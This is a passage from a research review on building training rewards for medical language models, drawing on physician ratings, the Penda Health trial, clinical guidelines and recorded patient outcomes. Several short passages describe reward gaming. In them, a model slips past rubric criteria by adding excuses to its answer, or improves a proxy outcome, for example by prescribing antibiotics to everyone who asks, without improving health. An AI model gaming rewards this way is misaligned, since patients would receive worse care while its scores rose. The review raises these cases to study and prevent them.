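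The physicians chose the original plans least often, in 22.7% of cases. A model with perfect "accuracy" would have made exactly the decisions in those plans. Matching them is therefore a poor target if the physicians judged well, but the plans may have been good and the physicians either poor judges of them or swayed mainly by the explanations. Liu and colleagues favour the explanation that the GRPO reward did not depend on the reasoning, so its quality slipped while the decisions improved slightly. That is plausible, but the ratings differed by only about a tenth of a point. When physicians must pick a single winner, a slight but consistent advantage can become a two-to-one lead. Only data on pregnancies and complications could show which model gave better advice.

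### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has produced the most direct evidence on whether better ratings mean better health. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to the language model GPT-4o at each stage of a visit but leaves every decision to the officer. The tool shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer can choose to read, and red for a serious concern the officer must acknowledge.

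Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where about half of the officers had the AI tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing whether the officer had used AI. In visits after a one-month adjustment period, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. All the officers who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care.

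The physicians judged visits strictly. The study's figures imply that they found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement usually makes a real difference between two groups harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so it does not account for the result.

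A more serious objection is that the physicians saw only the records. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the biggest improvement was in taking the patient's history, where errors fell by 32%. Some officers may have asked the same questions as before and written down more of the answers. When GPT-4.1 did the grading instead of physicians, it found a 22% fall in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because officers had already been revising their notes to meet a language model's criteria, which would resemble the reward hacking seen with rubrics. Better notes cannot explain the whole improvement, though, because the physicians also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions, which are part of the treatment itself.

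Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

### The randomised trial

A more rigorous test of AI Consult's effect on patients' health followed within weeks. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to AI Consult and left 51 without it, then analysed the results of 9,347 patients.

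Six Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* confirms that they did not know whether the officer had used AI. They again rated AI-assisted care higher, with about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians were partly grading text written by the AI.

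The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

The trial's main analysis uses an odds ratio, which here is the odds of treatment failure in the AI group divided by the odds in the other group. The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, so a ratio below 1 favours the AI. The unadjusted ratio was 1.08. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers obtained 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI Consult reduced treatment failure.

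### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw rates suggest slight harm, but the adjusted ratio suggests a benefit. This can happen if a larger share of the AI group's patients are at clinics where treatment often fails, for example because the patients there are sicker.

| Invented example | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
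| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 500 fail (0.6%) | 11 of 1,100 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,500 fail (2.2%) | 27 of 1,500 fail (1.8%) |

Patients do better with AI at both clinics, but the combined figures make the AI look worse. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids this mistake.

The Penda trial had very uneven groups of this kind because the researchers randomised officers, who saw different numbers of patients at different clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI group, compared with 90 of 675 at Pipeline. The adjusted analysis gives each clinic and each officer their own underlying failure rate, so differences between clinics distort it much less. Agweyu and colleagues do not report the number of failures at each clinic, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. A few busy officers with many failures could have had a similar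 effect.

The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate. A further analysis that also adjusted for patients' age, sex and diagnosis gave a similar ratio of 0.72. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but these are not independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Was the trial too small?

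Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions halve the failure rate, and a smaller benefit would still matter to a network with 400,000 visits a year. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The value 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the two terms in square brackets add to 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each group needs about 10,800 patients.

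That figure assumes patients are independent. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The researchers therefore multiplied the number of patients by 1.5.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | Allowing for shared officers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% | 42,600 | 63,900 |

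The trial had about 4,700 patients per group. If AI Consult really cut treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting the drop. The last row assumes that treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study. A trial would need nearly 128,000 patients in total to detect that reliably.

The trial's best estimate is a larger improvement than the physicians' ratings would predict. An odds ratio of 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures, compared with the 13% to 16% fall in rated errors. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, which rules out a large benefit. The result is compatible both with physicians' ratings being an excellent guide to outcomes and with the better-rated care having no effect.

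Serious events are even harder to study because they are rare. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or were hospitalized. The researchers report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference, and they decided not to extend theirs.

### Or do the ratings miss what matters?

Physicians' ratings also seem to reflect many things that make little difference to patients, at least in the short term. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about 4% of the patients reached by phone were not feeling better eight days later. Most of the errors therefore caused no harm that patients had noticed by then. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out that many people in primary care have illnesses that go away by themselves, so better reasoning may produce only "small changes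 in patient outcomes that are very difficult to measure".

Physicians can be right to penalize an error that doesn't change the patient's outcome. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, for example, costs money and encourages resistant bacteria, even though the patient recovers. But if a reward counted all errors equally, rare, dangerous mistakes would barely affect the average score, which is also a weakness of rubrics.

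In one result from 2025, worse ratings from physicians went with a better outcome. Of the patients who physicians judged had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all judged appropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients who wanted a medicine and got it felt satisfied, whether or not they needed it. Patients who received unnecessary medicines may also have been less ill. Either way, the problem may be the choice of outcome rather than the physicians' ratings. A system trained to reduce visits to other clinics could learn to prescribe antibiotics to everyone who asks.

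The trial's outcome also depended partly on opinion. Two physicians reviewed each reported event and decided whether it counted as a treatment failure, a category that included inappropriate prescriptions and missed diagnoses. The summaries they read did not show which group the patient was in, so their decisions should not have favoured either group. But the trial still compared one set of expert judgements with another that was closer to the patient's health.

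### Was 14 days too short?

Two weeks is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but far too short to show that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes, so the trial would have missed any benefit from better care for long-term conditions.

If AI Consult had such benefits, though, officers with the tool should already have diagnosed more hypertension and started treatment more often. They diagnosed it in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% in the control group, and started treatment in 17.4% of the newly diagnosed patients, compared with 23.5%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest a delayed benefit. Antibiotic prescribing also showed no clear difference. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of the patients with a fever whose care the physicians checked, and officers without it to 79%. A longer trial might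 therefore have found little more than this one did, at least for hypertension.

The family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20%. Patients' health might have improved more if officers had followed more of the advice. However, low uptake would not explain the gap between ratings and outcomes, because the physicians who preferred AI-assisted care were rating what officers had recorded rather than the tool's suggestions.

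In the two Penda studies, physicians' ratings showed an improvement with a few thousand records, while a trial of over 9,000 patients did not establish whether their health had benefited. Ratings are more sensitive, but nobody yet knows how much patients' health improves for a given improvement in ratings. Researchers could learn more by checking whether patients whose care physicians rated badly did worse than similar patients whose care they rated well. The trial collected both ratings and outcomes for up to 2,000 visits, although with a failure rate of 2%, that sample would contain only about 40 failures.

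### Ratings of doctors

*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* linked supervisors' ratings of American trainees to surveys of the patients those trainees saw in their first year of independent work. Trainees with higher ratings for professionalism and communication later got better reviews from patients, both overall and on every question about the doctor's behaviour. The link with clinical results is less clear, and the paper cites a study of general surgeons that found no association between supervisors' ratings and complications.

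This is only indirect evidence about AI, because rating a person over months of work is different from rating one answer. But it suggests that physicians are better at recognising good communication than at predicting who will have good clinical results. If so, developers have more reason to trust physicians' preferences on how to explain a diagnosis than on which treatment to recommend.

### How many devices have outcome evidence?

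Few other AI tools have been through a trial like Penda's. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of these trials, and a process measure, such as the speed of work, in three. Only the other three had a main outcome that patients would feel directly, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

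The true number is probably higher. The team found trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial a manufacturer did not list there. They also classified each trial by its main outcome alone, which excludes trials that recorded deaths as a secondary measure. But even if they missed nine in ten outcome trials, about 98% of the devices would still have none.

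More than three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, and most do a narrow job such as marking a suspicious area on a scan. Many reached the market through a route that requires the maker to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. A tool that advises on all of a patient's care can affect health in many more ways, but such counts may not include it. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so Penda could have introduced the tool at every clinic without measuring patient outcomes.

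## Can clinical guidelines serve as the reward?

A guideline panel has usually read studies that a physician rating AI answers has no time to look up. A reward based on the panel's recommendations would therefore draw on patient outcomes from those studies, without the developer having to collect any. The reward's quality depends on how the panel worked and how the developer turns recommendations into scores.

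### From studies to a recommendation

A panel starts with a narrow question that specifies a group of patients, a treatment or test, an alternative and the outcomes that matter. For example, it might ask whether low-risk patients like the woman with chest pain have fewer heart attacks if they get a stress test than if they go straight home. Ideally, researchers then search for every relevant study, and the panel judges how much to trust the results.

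The most widely used method for this judgement is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), according to *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*. GRADE rates the evidence separately for each outcome. Randomised trials start at high certainty and observational studies at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are prone to bias, conflict with each other, give imprecise results or address a somewhat different question, or if unfavourable results probably went unpublished. It can raise the rating of a careful observational study if the effect is very large, higher doses have bigger effects, or the remaining bias would tend to hide the effect.

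The final certainty rating is high, moderate, low or very low. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* defines high certainty as meaning that the true effect is close to the estimate, and low certainty as meaning that it may be substantially different.

The strength of a recommendation is a separate matter. In *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on childhood allergies, the panel also considered patients' values, cost, fairness and feasibility, and settled its recommendations by discussion. A strong recommendation means most patients should receive the treatment, while a weak one means the right choice may differ between patients, as *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions* explains.

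Strong recommendations can rest on weak evidence. For example, doctors don't need a randomised trial to recommend a transfusion for someone who is bleeding to death. The grading table in *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19* includes a grade 1C for treatments whose benefits clearly outweigh their risks even though the evidence is low quality.

### Turning a recommendation into a criterion

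Mutisya and colleagues propose a reward in which each rubric criterion is linked to a specific version of a guideline and weighted according to the evidence. An override applies when local circumstances make the recommendation unsuitable. In the same paper, which is a roadmap, they also propose adding feedback from patient outcomes as it arrives.

The chest pain guideline shows what such a criterion could look like. The override here is invented.

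| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | American chest pain guideline, 2021 version |
| Patients | Acute chest pain, with a risk below 1% of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days |
| Recommendation | Discharge without urgent cardiac testing is "reasonable" |
| Criterion | The answer advises discharge without urgent cardiac testing |
| Override | The patient could not get back to a hospital if the pain returned |

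Weighting a recommendation by both its strength and the certainty of its evidence counts uncertainty twice, because the guideline panel already considered certainty when choosing the strength. For example, a developer might give strong recommendations 2 points and weak ones 1, then multiply by 1 for high-certainty evidence and by 0.25 for very low. A transfusion strongly recommended on very low-certainty evidence would earn 0.5 points, while a weakly recommended treatment backed by excellent trials would earn 1. It may be better to set the weight by strength and potential harm, and use certainty to decide how confident the answer should sound.

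*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similarly built test called Med Evidence Bench. Physicians linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a dated source, and recorded its units and thresholds and the patients and region it applies to. They weighted the criteria by clinical importance and potential harm, and matched the wording to the evidence, for example by distinguishing "suggestive of" a disease from "diagnostic of" it.

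The facts that trigger an override should come from the case, never from the model's answer. Otherwise, the model could avoid any criterion by adding an excuse to its answer, such as that the clinic has no scanner.

### Training on imaging ratings

The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes ratings that are unusually convenient to use as a reward. Its panels rate a type of scan for a given condition as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate, and give written reasons. The ratings cover 257 topics, but an older survey found that fewer than 1% of clinicians used them as their main reference.

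*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) turned about 1,800 ratings for 30 conditions into training questions for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its best reward is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 if the model gives the panel's rating and 0 otherwise. The second measures how closely the model's reasoning resembles the panel's. A program scores each of the panel's reasons by its similarity to the closest sentence in the model's answer, then averages the scores. If four reasons score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the reward is 0.7 for a correct rating and 0 for a wrong one.

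About 64% of the ratings were "usually not appropriate", so a model that always gave this rating would be right that often. Tziakouri and Menolascina therefore used macro F1, which weights the three ratings equally and would give such a model only about 0.26. Their model scored 18% higher than one trained only on correct ratings and a tidy format. But their model also had access to summaries of the studies that the panels cited, and the simpler model did not, so the reward may explain only part of the improvement.

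They also left out ratings on which the panel reached no consensus. This makes the reward cleaner, but the model gets no training on questions that experts disagree about.

### Following the guideline and answering correctly

A guideline provides both an answer and the sequence of conditions and actions that leads to it. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) calls this sequence a decision flow. Rewarding the decision flow should discourage lucky guesses, but it raises two difficulties.

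Guidelines can reach the same conclusion by different valid steps. For example, a British and a Brazilian guideline both support high-sensitivity troponin tests for suspected acute coronary syndrome, but their steps differ. A reward based on one guideline's steps would penalise a model for following the other's. A model can also follow valid steps and still give the wrong answer, because those steps may lead to a test or an eligibility rule when the question is about something else.

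Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, mainly on MedGUIDE, a set of cases based on cancer guidelines. The table compares their method, GUIDER, with several other ways of training the model. Accuracy is a weighted score for correct answers, and adherence measures agreement with the guideline's route.

| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
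| The same, then reinforcement learning on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitating routes and answers | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Adding the routes to the imitation training raised adherence by 18.2 points but lowered accuracy by 14 points, of which reinforcement learning then recovered only 4.2. The models trained on answers alone became much more accurate, but their adherence barely improved. A developer would have had to measure both accuracy and adherence to notice both problems.

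Bhatt and Zitnik attribute the lost accuracy to the gap between routes and answers, and to having the model imitate only one route per case. The length of the examples may also have contributed, because when a long route comes before a short answer, most of the words the model learns to produce belong to the route. The result doesn't mean that following guidelines leads to worse treatment, because MedGUIDE's questions also come from guidelines and nobody measured what would have happened to patients.

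GUIDER makes a correct answer the condition for any credit. Its reward is

R = a + 0.2 · a · p

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p measures how well the model's route matches a set of plausible routes. The same model writes four candidate routes for each case in response to a different prompt, and candidates that cover more of the guideline's steps count for more. Meanwhile, it keeps practising on the guideline's own routes, so the candidates can improve during training.

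A wrong answer scores 0 even if its reasoning follows the guideline closely, and a correct answer scores at least 1, so adherence only affects how correct answers rank against each other. It can still have a large effect under GRPO, because when all four attempts at a question are correct, only adherence separates their scores.

GUIDER beat the best of three other clinical training methods by 3.3 points on accuracy and 3.1 on adherence. It also beat GPT-5.6-Sol, a much more general model, which scored 70.0 on accuracy and 67.2 on adherence. But on RealMedQA, a set of realistic clinical questions from outside the training data, GUIDER scored 1.9 out of 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 2.8.

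The route score is also crude, because it counts shared words. "Renal failure" and "kidney failure" score only a third, because they share one of three distinct words. The program ignores common words, and many standard lists of such words include "not". With one of those lists, "surgery recommended" and "surgery not recommended" would match perfectly.

### Rewarding good use of evidence

A developer can also reward the way a model handles evidence without prescribing a particular route to the decision. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for following five steps from evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring relevant evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the final decision. The model can search a medical library before answering, and a second language model checks each step against yes-or-no criteria.

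In one case, the answer depended on how many criteria for systemic inflammation a patient met. The trained model searched for the thresholds for temperature, heart rate and other signs. A comparison model without this training searched for the symptoms and treatment of the patient's underlying infection, which would not have helped it count the criteria.

Clinicians helped design 26 draft criteria, and an automatic procedure reduced them to 15. It merged criteria that measured nearly the same thing and removed any that sample answers met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time, because such criteria do little to separate good answers from bad ones. But the procedure would also remove a criterion against a rare and deadly mistake if 96% of the sample answers avoided that mistake. A medical expert reviewed the final list and could have restored such a criterion.

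The table shows average accuracy over seven medical benchmarks for two small models.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Reward for correct answers | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Plus one process score for the whole attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 |
| Plus a process score for each step (FaithMed) | 47.8 | 61.2 |

A process reward, which scores the steps taken to reach an answer, helped only when each step got its own score. When the whole attempt gets a single score, a sensible search loses credit if the model later misreads the results.

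Rewarding the process raised accuracy here, whereas imitating routes had lowered it in Bhatt and Zitnik's experiments. One likely reason is that FaithMed's criteria suit many different routes. Imitation also seems to have lowered accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, where the 4-billion-parameter model reached 59.5 when it first copied examples from a larger model and 61.2 when it didn't.

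Using evidence well is still different from following a guideline. When Bhatt and Zitnik applied FaithMed's method to their cancer cases, it scored 66.9 for adherence, compared with 73.5 for GUIDER. Even after training, the 4-billion-parameter model met only 41% of the criteria for applying evidence to the patient and 19% of those for assessing the decision.

### When several treatments are defensible

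Some developers have avoided guidelines because practice often departs from them. *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The model starts with a one-line summary of a patient, requests further details and then recommends a first treatment. A language model compares this work with the oncologist's documented plan and reasons, giving up to five points each for gathering information, choosing a treatment and reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus penalties for invalid requests or for never reaching a recommendation.

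The reward allows for more than one good treatment, since a clinically equivalent alternative can earn substantial credit. But adding the three scores together hides useful information. A model that gathers information perfectly but picks a poor treatment might score 5, 1 and 4, while one with the opposite fault might score 1, 5 and 4, and both would total 10. The team therefore also tried a variant of GRPO that compares attempts on each score before combining them. The model trained this way earned 79.6% more reward than the original 8-billion-parameter model and 18.8% more than GPT-5.2.

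Those gains measure agreement with one hospital's oncologists, so this reward is closer to expert preference than to a guideline. Chen and colleagues value departures from guidelines because these departures reflect the realities of care. Many probably do, for example when a patient is too frail for the standard drugs. Others may reflect habit, and a model rewarded for matching the record will learn both kinds.

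*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines guidelines with outcome data for liver cancer. The model is rewarded for ranking treatments consistently with guidelines and for estimating how long a patient will live. The two rewards are kept separate during training because they can conflict. The model learns to predict survival from the outcome data, but it still learns which treatments to recommend from the guidelines. In a hypothetical analysis of past patients rather than a trial, Cui and colleagues estimate a median survival of 51 months under the model's recommendations, compared with 29 and 32 months under two guidelines.

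### Knowing a guideline and using it

Current models would learn very little from being rewarded for reciting guidelines. Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on Med Evidence Bench, which has three levels.

| Level | What the model receives | Items | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question about a recommendation | 319 | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Standardised scenarios | A short case with a clear question and all the necessary facts | 852 | 0.292 to 0.658 |
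| Real-world scenarios | A full laboratory report, with the clinical problem left unstated | 365 | 0.182 to 0.447 |

Even the weakest model answered 311 of the 319 knowledge questions correctly, so a developer would need to build the reward from cases instead.

The fall in scores overstates the difference between knowing and using, because the levels also differ in answer format and scoring. Picking one of several options is easier than writing an answer that meets a checklist. In the real-world scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for spotting the relevant information but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence. To earn the matching points, even a correct answer had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt never asked for one.

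Missing citations cannot explain the average score of 0.160 for recommending what to do next, the part that matters most to the patient. But physicians did not take the same test, and they might also do badly on these checklists. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians' own answers met only about a third of the criteria that other physicians had written.

Models also do worse where a guideline gives little guidance. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used AI to generate 92 questions and 1,691 grading criteria from a lung cancer guideline and related evidence. GPT-5 scored 0.72 on factual questions, 0.68 on decisions that the evidence clearly supported and 0.45 where evidence was sparse or conflicting. The last score comes from only seven questions, and their criteria may be less reliable because the AI that wrote them also had less evidence to use.

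On the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.62 to 0.33 when questions about treatment decisions contained a false statement. This weakness matters for any guideline-grounded reward because training only on accurate case descriptions does not teach a model to detect premises that contradict the guideline.

### How much rests on strong trials?

Cardiology societies use their own two-part scale. The class of a recommendation gives its strength, from I (do this) through IIa and IIb to III (don't do this). The level of evidence is A for several randomised trials or one large one, B for a single trial or observational studies, and C for expert opinion.

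*Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf et al., 2019) counted 6,329 recommendations in the guidelines then in force. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja et al., 2025) did the same for 76 American and European guidelines published from 2013 to 2024.

| Level of evidence | American (2019 count) | European (2019 count) | Both (2025 count) |
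|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong trials | 8.5% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| B: one trial or observational studies | 50.0% | 31.0% | 40.0% |
| C: expert opinion | 41.5% | 54.8% | 46.0% |

If a developer turned each recommendation in the 2025 count into one equally weighted criterion, 46% of the available reward would come from expert opinion. If level B counted half as much as level A, and level C a quarter as much, expert opinion's share would fall to about 25%, and strong trials would supply about 31%. Using only level A would remove expert opinion but also discard six of every seven recommendations.

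Keeping only the strongest recommendations would not help much. Among the American recommendations in classes I and III, which tell doctors what to do or avoid, 12.9% had level A evidence and 38.2% rested on expert opinion. Some of that advice is too obvious to need a trial, but the class alone doesn't distinguish it from advice that is merely customary.

### Advice that later turns out to be wrong

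Customary advice sometimes fails when tested. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 medical reversals among 3,017 trials. A medical reversal is an established practice that a trial finds no better than doing less or than an older treatment.

National stroke guidelines recommended long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots developed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, while harmful effects occurred in 5% with the stockings and 1% without them. Before that trial, a model rewarded for following the guidelines would have learned to recommend the stockings.

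The 396 reversals make up 13% of all the trials but about 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so the 24% can't be applied to medicine as a whole. Some of the reversals are also debatable. For example, annual mammography for women in their forties counts as a reversal, but the trial estimated 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer and was too small to rule out no effect. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals, or 4% of trials, in a similar search of oncology journals.

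Guidelines can take years to reflect a new trial, and models then take longer still. Gomes and colleagues gave the cardiology guidelines an average of only 1.6 out of 7 for their updating procedures. When a new version appears, the developer has to find every criterion based on the old one. Zhao and colleagues' version links make that search possible, though the team has not yet tried it across successive versions. The developer also has to retrain the model, which otherwise keeps following the old version. Cui and colleagues suggest putting small updates into their model's standing instructions, which is faster but relies on the instructions overriding its training.

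### Patients and places that guidelines overlook

Most guidelines address one disease at a time, but many patients have several. In a 2005 paper, the geriatrician Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five chronic conditions, including diabetes and osteoporosis, and found that she would have to take 12 medicines.

A reward that sums guideline criteria would favor recommending all 12 drugs, because each guideline adds points for its own drugs and none deducts points for the total burden. The developer would have to write a separate criterion for that burden, with little guidance on how many drugs are too many.

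One disease can also change how well a treatment for another works. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that guidelines recommended the antidepressant mirtazapine as a first choice for patients of any age, but it worked no better than a placebo when researchers tested it in people with both depression and Alzheimer's disease.

Guidelines also differ by region. Mutisya and colleagues warn that sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases and mismatches between regional guidelines are particular problems in poorer countries. A clinic in Nairobi may lack the scanner needed to follow an American guideline. The opposite problem can arise in Med Evidence Bench, where most of the sources are Chinese and an answer based on an equivalent international guideline may therefore earn no credit.

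Evidence grades also vary between societies. *Heart Failure Management in 2023* reports that Canadian, European and American panels define the grades differently and use their own judgement in applying them. Fanaroff and colleagues compared 17 topics covered by both the American and European cardiology societies and found level A evidence for 7.5% of American recommendations and 13.3% of European ones. The panels could draw on much the same trials, so part of the gap may come from how they word and grade their advice. A developer who mixed guidelines without adjusting the grades could give more weight to whichever society grades more generously.

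### Is a guideline just expert opinion?

Panels of experts write clinical guidelines, and almost half of the recommendations in cardiology rest on nothing stronger than expert opinion. Even with excellent trials, a panel has to decide how much benefit justifies a given harm or cost. Sceptics could fairly describe a reward based on guidelines as expert preference with more citations.

The best defense of guidelines is that other people can check a panel's work. A good panel records the question it asked, the studies it reviewed and a grade for the evidence, whereas a physician who prefers one answer to another records only a vote. Developers can use the grade to give less weight to recommendations based on opinion, and critics can show that the panel misread a trial. When the stockings failed in a trial, anyone whose criteria were linked to guideline versions could have found the criteria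 that recommended them. *ClinAlign* uses 7,034 majority votes, and no trial could show so directly which of them to discard.

This reply works better for some guidelines than others. Gomes and colleagues found that 27 of 29 American cardiology guidelines described a systematic search for evidence, but 45 of 47 European ones did not mention one. Without a documented search, readers can check the studies a panel cites but cannot tell which ones it overlooked. The American guidelines are therefore much easier to defend as more than opinion, even though they contain fewer level A recommendations.

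A grader who has checked the evidence must also judge whether it applies to the particular patient. When three physicians graded answers for Med Evidence Bench, they agreed least about whether a model had applied the evidence correctly (kappas between 0.48 and 0.69), even though they had the criterion and its source in writing.

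## What do recorded patient outcomes measure?

Hospital records can show whether a patient survived without relying on expert opinion, but they also reflect the care patients received, the tests doctors chose to order and the way staff coded the results. A model trained to improve a recorded outcome can raise its score through any of these without making anyone healthier.

### Healthcare costs as a measure of need

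Many American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy outcome, a measurable quantity that stands in for the health result of interest.

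Sicker people usually cost more, but a patient who struggles to get an appointment costs less than an equally ill patient who sees a doctor every month. In the United States, unequal access to care means that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. Even a model that predicts cost perfectly will therefore give Black patients scores that are too low for their needs.

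Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes a comparison of the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical histories. Among patients the software classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores. Black and white patients with equal spending still differed in need, because more of the money for Black patients went to crises such as emergency visits for diabetes complications. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

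To correct the problem, the researchers worked with the software's maker to train it on a different label that combined health and cost. This cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The case is now the standard warning against choosing an outcome because it is easy to obtain. Measures of illness also need checking, because patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

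### When good care makes an illness look harmless

Deaths are much harder to misread than costs, but developers can still draw wrong conclusions from them. In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of their programs learned simple rules from past cases, including that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

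Patients with both asthma and pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there was very effective. Without it, their risk would have been much higher than average, so sending them home because they were predicted to be at low risk would have been dangerous.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern, but people could not see it by inspecting them. The team could have corrected the asthma problem, but it rejected the networks because it could not tell what else they had learned, perhaps that pregnancy was protective too. It chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of risk factors that people can inspect, although its AUC on one dataset was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that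 a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

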